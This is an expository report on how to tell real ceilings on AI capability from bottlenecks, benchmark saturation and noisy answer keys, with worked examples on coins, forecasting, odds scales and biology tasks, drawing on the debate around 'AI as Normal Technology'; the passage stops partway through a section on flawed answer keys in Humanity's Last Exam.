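# Ceilings on AI capability in particular fields, and how much headroom biology has left

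## What a capability ceiling is

A capability ceiling is the best result that any system could reach on a stated task, given stated information. In debates about how far artificial intelligence (AI) will improve, some argue that it will stall in fields where outcomes are partly random, the data do not exist, or each experiment takes years. Others answer that most limits once blamed on a field turned out to be limits of people or of the methods of the time. Biology has evidence for both views. Its measurements are noisy and its experiments slow, but AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, already outperforms people at that task.

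Results stop improving when AI reaches a real ceiling, but also when a test can no longer measure progress or when data is scarce, so the three are hard to tell apart from results alone. Most of the vocabulary exists to distinguish them.

### A coin, and what the caller knows about it

Over a long run of tosses, nobody can predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time, so the ceiling on accuracy is 50%. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best strategy is to call heads on every toss, and the ceiling is 70%. The other 30% is irreducible error, which remains even for a perfect predictor because the outcome is partly random given the information available.

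A guesser who tries to imitate the coin by calling heads on a random seven tosses in ten does worse, getting 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of tosses right. If nobody has done better, there are 12 percentage points of headroom, the distance between the best current result and the ceiling on a stated score. If trained people all guessed this way, 58% would also be the human level, meaning the result of trained people on the same task. Human level can lie anywhere below the ceiling. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human ability, that the human threshold moves because better technology and education make people more capable. In the coin example, people who learned to always call heads would go from 58% to 70%.

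The same split appears in the score that developers use to train language models. Such a model gives a probability to each possible next word, and its loss is a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to the actual word shrinks. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) breaks the expected loss into two parts:

loss = H(Y | X) + E[KL(P ‖ Q)]

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the outcome Y that remains after you know X. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities Q are from the true ones P, and it is zero for a perfect predictor. For the 70% coin, H is 0.88 bits. A forecaster who says "50%" before every toss has a loss of 1 bit, so 0.12 bits are reducible. In the paper's idealised setting, the loss approaches H(Y | X) as the model and its training data grow without limit, but never falls below it.

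The ceiling depends on what the predictor knows (X), even for a fair coin. A coin flip follows ordinary mechanics and looks random because of small differences in how the coin leaves the hand. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, recorded 350,757 flips to test a physics model in which a wobbling coin slightly favours the side that faced up at the start. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, as expected. But the coins landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time, so a caller who sees the starting side has a ceiling of about 50.8%. Knowing who is flipping also helps with some people. One participant's coins landed on their starting side in 60.1% of 2,800 flips, though most participants stayed much closer to 50%. A camera that measured the coin's speed and spin in flight would raise the ceiling much further, because by then the coin's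 motion largely determines how it will land.

Since Edward Lorenz's work in 1969, meteorologists have put the limit of skilful day-by-day weather forecasts at roughly two weeks, because tiny errors in the starting conditions grow until they swamp the forecast. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that using machine learning to adjust the starting conditions kept hindcasts (forecasts of weather that has already happened) skilful to at least 33 days. The gains were smaller when an independent weather model used the same starting conditions, so part of the improvement probably came from compensating for the first model's own errors. The result shows that starting conditions that support a month-long forecast exist, but forecasters can't yet measure them on the day. With today's instruments, the ceiling may still be about two weeks.

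### Plateaus and bottlenecks

A plateau is a stretch in which results stop improving, whatever the cause. The guesser who stays at 58% for years is on a plateau. The cause in that case is a bottleneck rather than a ceiling, because more data, another method or more experiments would raise the limit.

Evidence about plateaus often comes from scaling trends, which describe how measured results change with compute (computing power), data, model size or time. Analysts fit a curve to the trend and read off its asymptote, the value that the curve approaches but never passes. That value is a ceiling only if no new method or kind of data could shift the curve, and analysts can't tell that from the curve.

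Experiments can sometimes show which part of a system limits its performance. *Don't gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) studies AI research systems with three parts: a generator (usually a language model) that proposes solutions, a scorer that grades them, and a search program that decides which earlier attempts the generator sees next. It defines a generator ceiling, the highest score the generator has any chance of producing under any prompt, and a system ceiling, which counts only the prompts the search program can build. Nobody can observe either ceiling directly, but an engineer can swap parts and compare the results. If several different search programs all end at the same score, the generator is probably the limit, and a longer run will not help. If the generator could reach the target but the search program never builds a prompt that gets it there, the engineer should change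 the search program.

Ellis and Castro tried this in more than 760 runs on three hard optimisation problems. With only 60 attempts per run, the right choice of parts raised performance by 13 to 67%, and leading commercial models sometimes did worse than open ones. Someone who saw only one badly matched system could easily have mistaken its plateau for the limit of the problem. In this report's terms, even the generator ceiling is a bottleneck, because using another model would move it.

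### Four sources of an apparent limit

A ceiling can come from the score used to measure ability. If a class takes a spelling test of ten easy words, the good spellers and the national champion all get ten, because the test cannot measure any greater skill. Researchers call this saturation when it happens to an AI benchmark, and a harder test fixes it. A score can also fail at the bottom of its range. Ellis and Castro describe scorers that give zero to every invalid solution, however close it came, so the search gets no information about which ones were closer. Errors in the answer key also limit scores, because a perfect predictor loses marks for being right. The highest score it could still get is the noise ceiling.

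Some ceilings come from chance in the thing being predicted. Nobody can predict the winning ticket in an honest raffle, even after studying past raffles. This limit stays fixed as long as the task and the available information stay the same, but people can change the task. For example, the raffle's organiser can say beforehand how many winners there will be, though not who they will be.

**Missing information or data.** A prediction can be limited by missing information about the case at hand or by a lack of past examples to learn from. Supplying the missing information raises the ceiling itself, as the camera does for the coin. For example, a guess at a baby's sex is right about half the time before any scan, and an ultrasound image raises that to close to 100%. But people need many examples to learn to read a scan. A shortage of examples is a bottleneck, and collecting more of them brings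 results closer to the existing ceiling.

**The pace of the outside world.** Genewein and colleagues count the need to run some experiments in real time, because nobody can simulate them precisely enough, among the fundamental limits on any intelligence. Their examples include biological organisms and economies. A grower who plants a new variety of apple waits years for a proper crop, however intelligent the grower is. Planting many varieties at once helps, and so does finding an early sign of a good tree, or simulating the tree if anyone can do that accurately.

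The two that people most often confuse are chance and missing information. The coin is an example, since people treated it for centuries as the model of pure chance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, defines irreducible error as "unavoidable error due to the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", where stochasticity means randomness. The essay places human performance close to that limit in forecasting geopolitical events and in persuading people to act against their own interest. That claim depends on whether the randomness is inherent or only reflects what forecasters happen to know at the time, and a flat record of past performance is not enough to establish which.

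### Published classifications

Several authors have drawn up lists of what might stop AI, mostly with AI as a whole in mind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks where AI that improves AI would level off, and gives six possibilities:

- the limits of intelligence itself, since even an optimal reasoner needs experiments and cannot predict every chaotic system
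- the limits of intelligence per unit of resource
- the limits of the hardware paradigm, such as silicon chips
- the limits of the algorithmic paradigm, such as neural networks
- the limits of the training data
- an earlier stall, from some weakness in the AI that began the process

Here, "ceiling" means only a limit on intelligence itself or on intelligence per unit of resource. Better chips, algorithms or data would overcome other limits, but Ord argues in part that progress could stop at one of them well before reaching a ceiling.

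Genewein and colleagues list fundamental limits separately from bottlenecks. The fundamental limits include the speed of light, the real-time pace of the physical world, the finite precision of measurement, and the limits of logic and computation. They pair each bottleneck with possible remedies, such as simulations and AI-generated data for a shortage of training text. They say they cannot tell which bottlenecks would halt progress for years and which would only slow it. They also concede that it is hard to tell from the fundamental limits whether a given feat, such as "curing" ageing, is possible.

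| Source of the apparent limit | In Ord | In Genewein and colleagues | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Measures that stop at 100% | No scalable way to grade superhuman work | A harder or finer test |
| Chance | Chaotic systems that even an optimal reasoner cannot predict | Limits on prediction from finite measurement | Nothing, for the same task and information |
| Missing information or data | Training data that lack what people do not put into words | Too little good training data | New measurements, simulation, self-generated data |
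| Pace of the outside world | A minimum time for each round of improvement | Real time; the time it takes to build things | Parallel trials and simulation, in part |

Most of the limits the table omits concern chips, energy, algorithms and logic. These affect AI in every field, so they do little to explain why it would stall in one field and not in another.

Two further papers differ mainly in emphasis. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives limits for large language models from the theory of computation, information theory and the way models handle long texts, and concludes that engineering can approach these ceilings but not pass them. It leaves open how large the unavoidable error is in any particular domain, which we would need to know to judge a field. *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings* (2026) accepts that absolute limits exist but argues that the limits with the most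 effect in practice are ceilings that became fixed too early, which are effectively bottlenecks.

### A task is not a field, and speed is not level

A capability ceiling applies to a particular task. If one system does a routine job correctly 99% of the time and its successor does so 99.9% of the time, the percentage score rises by less than one point and has 0.1 points of headroom left. The average number of jobs per failure, however, rises from 100 to 1,000, and that measure has no upper limit. Ord uses these two measures to show that a curve can rise to infinity when the only real-world change is that reliability reaches 100%. A system that reaches 100% has hit the ceiling for that task, but it may still lack abilities the task doesn't require, and another system could solve much harder problems of the same kind, or the same problems with far less computing.

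People can always set new tasks in a field, so mathematics has no top score, even though a quiz on the multiplication table does. Checking a claim that AI is near its ceiling "in biology" or "in medicine" therefore requires first specifying the tasks it covers. Proof that one task has a low ceiling is only weak evidence about the ceilings of related tasks.

How good AI gets is also easily confused with how fast its work takes effect. Ord distinguishes a limit on the level capability can reach from a limit on how fast it can rise. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time and multiplies capability by the same factor, growth settles into a steady exponential. The minimum time slows this growth without lowering the ceiling.

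Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about speed. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but expect the economic effects to take decades, because somebody has to turn each new method into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop of practice and improvement over more than twenty years, because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before. Electric power took nearly forty years after the first central generating station to show up in productivity figures. These examples are good evidence of delay, but they don't bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting and persuasion, which is about how capable AI can become and needs separate evidence.

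### How AI systems improve

Compute is the input that has grown most predictably. Developers use it to train larger models on more data and, increasingly, to let a finished model work longer on each question. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplying these figures and rounding down gives about ten times more effective compute each year. All three figures are uncertain, and their product is more uncertain still.

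Another possible limit is data. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of human writing, and by doing so picks up facts and patterns of reasoning. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that good text may run short later this decade. In many scientific fields, the measurements a model would need have never been plentiful.

The third ingredient is practice on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Mathematics and programming suit this method because checking an answer takes little time or compute. Ord notes that much recent progress came this way, and that performance may plateau in domains without such checks, even with unlimited compute.

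*Grounded Scaling* (2026) makes the stronger claim that adding compute without changing the data and checks runs into a ceiling, whose height depends on the amount of verifiable signal from the real world. In this report's terms, that limit is a bottleneck, because more signal would move it. The claim still suggests looking at where a field that seems stuck can get more signal. If the field has a good simulator, developers can turn compute directly into new data and checks; otherwise, someone has to take real-world measurements.

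## The arguments for and against limits that differ by field

The best-known case for limits in particular fields is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about forecasting and persuasion, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It runs roughly like this:

1. Some outcomes have a high irreducible error.
2. In forecasting and persuasion, trained people are already close to that error.
3. So AI cannot do much better than trained people at either.

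### Are trained people near the limit?

Almost nobody disputes that some outcomes are partly random, but it is hard to say how much of the error in a given case is irreducible. In a 2025 interview with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Narayanan discussed software that predicts who will commit a crime. He said that some crimes are premeditated, but others are committed on the spur of the moment or depend on later chance events. He and Kapoor reviewed the evidence and found the predictions not very accurate. One fair reading, in their view, is that the software has learned only that people with more past arrests are more likely to be arrested again. The low accuracy is consistent with high irreducible error, but also with poor data, because the records show whom the police arrested rather than who committed crimes.

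The dispute is mostly about whether people are already close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reason from the kind of advantage a machine could have, without measuring how close people are. They think human ability depends mainly on knowledge and tools, and that our important biological handicap is slowness. Computers far surpassed people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, but they argue that forecasting does not. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up from September 2025, adds that the computation in forecasting is fairly simple, so a trained team with simple software can get almost everything out of the available data.

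Human results that have stopped improving would not confirm this, because the coin guessers stuck at 58% have stopped improving too. Forecasters with the same training, sources and tools might all stop improving at the same level for the same reason.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, accepts in its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that some error is irreducible, but it sees no reason to place that limit at the human level. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits. By 2010 they would have pointed to superforecasters, the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and by 2020 to teams of superforecasters. The group concedes that there may be little room left for improvement, and that forecasting supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case better than most examples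 do.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this history supports them, since they never thought human ability was fixed. They say in the guide that irreducible error can also change over time. Better polling makes elections easier to forecast, and AI may help people learn to forecast better. So they expect advances in AI to improve the performance of both people and machines.

With this reply, the prediction still holds but is much less useful for estimating headroom. Suppose a team of forecasters gets 60% of a set of questions right, and a new AI tool raises the team's score to 75%. The AI working alone also gets 75%. AI has not outperformed people who use AI, so the prediction holds, even though there were at least 15 percentage points of headroom above the team's original score. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, similarly argues that if the unit being compared is a human plus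 AI, every improvement in AI counts for the human, which makes the claim nearly true by definition.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are unsure how much allowance to make for "minor human limitations", such as poor calibration in forecasting. A calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. Whether miscalibration is minor depends on the forecaster. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a perfect forecaster says "70%" every time and scores 0.21 on average. An overconfident one who says "90%" every time scores 0.25, no better than saying "50%" every time, and all of that forecaster's headroom comes from poor calibration.

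The other weak point is the idea that speed is machines' main advantage over people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that neither protein structure prediction nor theorem proving depends on speed the way chess does. It reports that accuracy in protein structure prediction had stalled at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that both tasks turned out to involve a great deal of computation. But that reply would make it hard to tell beforehand which fields are like chess, and their argument depends on knowing that forecasting is not.

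Some of the limits Narayanan describes are bottlenecks rather than ceilings. He told EFF that doctors are held back by gaps in what medical research has taught them about how the body and drugs work, not by slow thinking. An AI that reads the same research has the same gaps in its knowledge, so it may have little advantage over the best doctors for now, but more research would close those gaps.

He said that people have hit "the ceiling of performance" in writing, and that no magic piece of text could persuade you of something you never wanted to believe. He also said it isn't clear what being a better writer means. If readers cannot agree on what counts as better, there is no score, so writers can't have reached the highest one. Persuasion can be measured, because a researcher can check whether readers changed their minds or their behaviour, so his claim about persuasion could turn out to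 be wrong.

### Fields where checking answers is expensive

If AI improves fastest by practising on problems whose answers a program can check, it should improve more slowly in the many fields where a program can't check the answers. This argument from training doesn't depend on any claim about randomness.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a 2025 essay, puts this as a rule: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

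- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely
- the check can rank solutions, and not only pass or fail them

A sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check, whereas a new diet is easy to propose but finding out whether it improves health would take years. Willison (2025) quotes a shorter version of this point from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who asks to what extent an AI can "practice" something. To practice, the AI has to be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts and get a reward for the good ones.

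A limit often applies to some tasks within a field and not to others. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of law, where sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, but reasonable lawyers disagree about how best to draft a filing. They add that automating the work that is hardest to evaluate would change the profession most.

Even if all this is right, it describes a bottleneck, as Wei says. People can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a maths problem or tests for a program. Developers also use rubrics, which split the judgement of an open-ended answer into explicit criteria. *CARE-RL* (2026) cites several studies in which rubrics extended this kind of training beyond automatically checkable fields.

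There is less evidence than one might expect that fields improve at different speeds. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compared four measures of progress and found strong signs of acceleration in three. On those three, reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up, though it has not shown this. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, also consists of programming tasks that a machine can score. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the lack of acceleration to the test's limit of five attempts and its ban on outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for.

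*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examined nine benchmarks and Tesla's self-driving software. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human professional. In software, science questions and contest mathematics, horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The self-driving horizon doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

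This looks like good evidence against limits that differ by field, but METR points out that benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so a survey of them mostly leaves out the fields the argument is about. Self-driving was the one case from outside benchmarks, and it improved the slowest.

#### Whether practice in one field helps in another

The main objection is that AI may not need to practise in every field. In the 2025 conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks Narayanan what would happen if training on games, code and simulations carried over to messier work. Narayanan agrees that substantial carry-over would count against his view.

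Experiments since then have found some transfer from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of one small language model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition maths, with a program marking its answers. Another was trained on open-ended chat, with its replies scored by a reward model (a second model trained on human preferences). On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, maths training raised the win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%, and chat training raised it to 61.2%, so maths training produced a little under half the gain. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, reached only 30.3%.

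Carry-over from chat to maths was stronger. Chat practice took the model from 71.6% to 79.2% on a set of maths problems, almost level with maths practice at 79.8%, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. So a strict check may matter less than Wei's rule suggests, at least for models this small. But the conversation test is limited as a guide to science, because another language model judges which reply is better. A high score shows that the judging model preferred the replies, and doesn't establish whether a claim about a cell, for example, is true.

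How much training in one field helps in another also depends on the fields. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for models trained in one of four areas and tested on the other three. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guarantee was higher than for the model without this training. Maths was the most useful area to train on, but training on any other area left the guaranteed accuracy in maths about the same or lowered it. For database queries, the guaranteed accuracy stayed below 13% whichever other area the model had trained on.

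Working habits may carry over between fields more than knowledge does. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), practice on 1,700 programming tasks improved a model on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The paper attributes this to "a way of finishing work", since the model already had most of the knowledge it needed. Better working habits could make an AI a better research assistant in biology, but they would not reveal what a protein does if nobody has measured it.

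Sceptics also think that models generalise poorly. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, quotes OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". But slow progress on hard-to-check work can be easy to miss. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models, released over three years, tried to reproduce the same piece of research. A pass-or-fail mark made the ability seem to appear suddenly, while a finer score showed steady improvement. The earliest attempts were so far off that a checker would have had nothing to grade, and the task itself would have looked impossible to verify.

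#### Experiments as the check

Claims in biology, unlike the quality of an essay, can be checked by experiment. For example, a laboratory can test whether a molecule proposed by an AI blocks an enzyme. Biology has some of Wei's properties, since scientists broadly agree on what would count as success and a laboratory can often test many candidates at once. It mainly lacks speed, and results are often noisy. *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis*, a 2026 blog post, states the pessimistic view that a faster reasoner doesn't help if the lab takes six months to run a trial. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies will not, and should not, let anyone run many more experiments on people just because an AI could learn from them.

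The AI Futures Project replies that the number of experiments an AI needs depends on how much it learns from each one. Self-driving software took two decades to develop, while some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The group sees no reason why AI should stay less efficient than people, or stop at their level. (The comparison flatters teenagers somewhat, since they arrive with sixteen years' practice at seeing and moving. It is partly another example of carry-over.)

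Learning more from each trial speeds up research, but only up to a point. Suppose each trial takes six months and can't start until the previous one ends. A researcher who needs 20 trials will take ten years, and one who needs five will take two and a half. Even a researcher who needs only one must wait six months, unless somebody finds a quicker test or can predict the result well enough to skip the trial.

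Besides delays, mistakes also matter. Narayanan tells Cotra that AI agents work best where errors do little harm. A user can correct a bad research summary, but a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing has already spent the money. By the same reasoning, an AI can practise freely on cells in a dish but hardly at all on patients.

### Human level and fallen walls

The arguments against such limits are more general. The simplest is that there is no particular reason for the maximum to be at human level. The AI Futures Project compares putting the ceiling at the level of the best people to concluding that the speed of light is 25 miles per hour because the fastest runner reaches that speed. Evolution did not select people for forecasting scores, so it would be a coincidence if they had ended up at the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their claim was about what trained people can do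 with tools, not about biology.

People do sometimes reach the ceiling, though, when a task is easy enough or random enough. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, and no machine will ever do better. So the argument is a good reason not to assume that the ceiling is at human level, but it gives no estimate of where the ceiling is.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a second argument, from the history of chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and in 1978 he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the rematch in 1997. For years afterwards he maintained that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By around 2013, according to the critique, the person had stopped contributing anything. Narayanan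 and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, and the critique predicts that those people will also stop adding anything to what AI can do alone.

Levy's prediction about chess held for ten years and later failed, as we would expect if the limit was a temporary bottleneck. AI has since passed supposed limits in protein structure and theorem proving too, so anyone who now proposes a new limit has to explain why it will last.

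But a list of broken limits is a biased sample because it omits the limits that have held. If critics have named twenty limits and eight have been broken, the list includes only those eight. Limits that hold are rarely news. Inventors have failed for centuries to build a perpetual-motion machine, and nobody reports each new failure. Some limits can also be proved. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

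Forecasts that AI would overcome a limit have also failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to overtake radiologists, but the Mayo Clinic has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%, according to the British magazine Prospect. This shows a failed forecast about jobs more than a limit on capability, because a hospital can hire more radiologists for many reasons even if AI reads scans well.

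The supposed limits that AI has already passed were in fields with plentiful examples or easy ways to check answers. A chess game has a winner, a computer can check a formal proof, and laboratories had already worked out many protein structures that a program could learn from and be tested against. These successes are therefore stronger evidence about other fields with either feature than about fields with neither, where AI should struggle according to the argument from training.

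The last argument is that AI keeps gaining new kinds of skill. In 2021 language models could not do arithmetic reliably and wrote only short snippets of code. They now write whole programs and prove new theorems. This record suggests that AI will become good at things it is bad at today, which is a fair reason to distrust any list of things AI will never do. Yet much of the growth has been in work that exists as text or code. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would make AI's spread into new fields look faster than it is. Nor does gaining a skill in a new field show how far AI can improve there. An AI that learned to forecast elections, for example, would still face whatever irreducible error elections have.

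### What each side would have to show

Cotra and Narayanan come closest to saying what evidence would change someone's mind about the argument from training. Narayanan names substantial carry-over from games to open-ended tasks, and truly convincing simulations. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra agrees that carry-over is the thing to measure, but points out that outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on, so they can't easily tell whether a task was new to it.

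Suppose someone claims that AI is close to the limit in predicting which patients will respond to a drug. They have to state what information the predictor has about each patient, because a genome or a blood test may raise the ceiling above what age and symptoms allow. They also need evidence of how much the outcome varies when that information stays the same, and of how often the records misstate whether a patient responded. They need all of this to work out what a perfect predictor would score and compare it with the best score so far.

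The claim that there is plenty of headroom also needs evidence beyond the fact that people were wrong about chess. Its supporters could show that patients who look alike in today's records differ in some measurable way that affects their response, or that a model improves when it gets more cases of the same kind. If the improvement depends on new trials, they also have to say how long the trials would take and who would agree to take part.

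## Choosing a score and stating the claim

"AI will hit a limit in biology" is hard to test because almost any result fits it. If a program designs a useful enzyme next year, the limit can move to cells, and if cells give way it can move to patients. A testable version names a task, a score, the information allowed, a comparison group and a date. Here is one, with invented numbers:

> Until the end of 2030, no system given only amino-acid sequences will be more than 80% accurate at predicting which of 1,000 newly chosen human proteins *E. coli* bacteria can make in a form that dissolves in water. Protein biochemists with the same sequences and the software of 2026 are 72% accurate.

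Each part of the claim rules out a way of defending it after it has failed. "Newly chosen" excludes proteins whose results a model may have seen in training. The score also needs a baseline, because if 70% of the proteins dissolve, someone who says "yes" every time gets 70%, and the biochemists' 72% is only two points better. The claim has to state what information is available, because knowing the result of a small trial batch, or even the temperature at which the bacteria grow, could raise the ceiling. Limiting the experts to 2026 software keeps later AI tools from raising the human score as well.

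A score of 81% in 2028 would refute the claim. If the best score were still 79% at the end of 2030, the forecast would be correct, but that would show only that scores had plateaued. Anyone who thinks 80% is a ceiling also has to explain what prevents higher scores, for instance that repeated laboratory measurements of the same protein disagree often enough to limit the score.

### Percentages and odds

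Of the five parts, the score most easily creates a limit that isn't there. Like the average number of jobs per failure, odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one) can keep rising when a percentage has almost reached 100. Suppose a system's odds grow about tenfold every year:

| Year | Score | Odds (right : wrong) | Gain on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 : 99 | – |
| 2 | 10% | 1 : 9 | 9 points |
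| 3 | 50% | 1 : 1 | 40 points |
| 4 | 90% | 9 : 1 | 40 points |
| 5 | 99% | 99 : 1 | 9 points |
| 6 | 99.9% | 999 : 1 | 0.9 points |

Someone who plots the percentage sees a slow start, two spectacular years and then a stall. In odds, the pace hardly changes.

Neither scale is right for every purpose. A hospital that reads 1,000 scans avoids 90 mistakes when accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, but only nine more when it rises to 99.9%, so for the hospital the gains shrink. For long chains of work, the second improvement matters more than the first. If a laboratory procedure has 100 steps that must all succeed, and errors are independent, it almost never works at 90% accuracy per step, works 37% of the time at 99%, and works 90% of the time at 99.9%.

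Odds are also harder to measure near the top. On a test of 1,000 questions, 99.9% means one mistake, and a second mistake halves the odds. Odds also don't remove a real ceiling. They stop at 7 to 3 for the coin that lands heads 70% of the time. So it helps to plot both the percentage and the odds. If the percentage flattens while the odds keep climbing, the percentage scale is causing the plateau, but if both flatten, the plateau has another cause.

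One possibility is that the score averages different kinds of tasks. Suppose a biology test has 90 questions on textbook facts and ten on planning experiments. A model gets 95% of the facts right every year, while its score on experiments goes from 10% to 20% to 40%. Its average rises only from 86.5% to 89.5%, because most of the progress a biologist would care about is in a tenth of the questions.

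### Saturation and stagnation

When the best models all score about the same, the test may have little room left to measure improvement, or the models may have stopped improving for other reasons. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are approaching the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is stagnated. Five models bunched at 96% would suggest saturation. If they bunch at 35%, the cause could be a weakness the models share, too few questions, or faults in the test, and a new kind of model might score well above the rest.

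To measure this across many benchmarks, they built an index from the scores of the top five models. It compares the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance alone might produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, with SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the first and fifth scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of questions. The index is 1 when the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The ordinary formula for the error of a percentage divides by n, but the paper uses √n instead. Test sizes ranged from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the square root keeps the biggest tests from dominating.

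The choice between the square root and the full number of questions changes the index a lot. On a test of 2,500 questions, the best model might score 90% and the fifth 87%. With the square root, the test counts as having 50 questions, SE is 6.4 points, and the index is 0.80, which the paper classes as high saturation. With all 2,500 questions, SE is 0.9 points and the index is practically zero. When the researchers switched to the full number for their whole sample, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five classes.

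Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks and at least 0.9 for 14. The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends partly on the square root. The 29 may also include some stagnated benchmarks, because the index uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. A benchmark on which the top five models scored between 34% and 35% would get a very high index. Akhtar and colleagues warn against reading such a cluster as a solved task.

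Saturation was most consistently associated with age and test size. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, as expected from the formula, because more questions make SE smaller. Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the benchmarks were private. Tests with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests.

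When judging a ceiling claim, it helps to ask how far the top scores are from the best possible score, which is often below 100%, and how anyone knows what the best possible score is.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 100 of them. A perfect solver gets 900 marks, so the noise ceiling is 90%. The best model scores 80% one year and 88% the next. If neither year's model ever matches a wrong key, the first got 800 of the 900 sound questions right and the second got 880. Real errors fell from 100 to 20, or from 10 percentage points to 2, while the published error rate fell only from 20% to 12%.

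Cutting real errors by another factor of five, to four, would raise the score only to 89.6%. On a chart, the curve flattens just under 90%, as it would if the remaining questions were unanswerable. Switching to odds doesn't help, because the odds of an answer being marked correct can't exceed 9 to 1. The fix is to correct the answer key, or at least to measure headroom against a ceiling of 90% instead of 100%.

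In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects. That summer, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research agents, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using a literature-searching agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers to these questions and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

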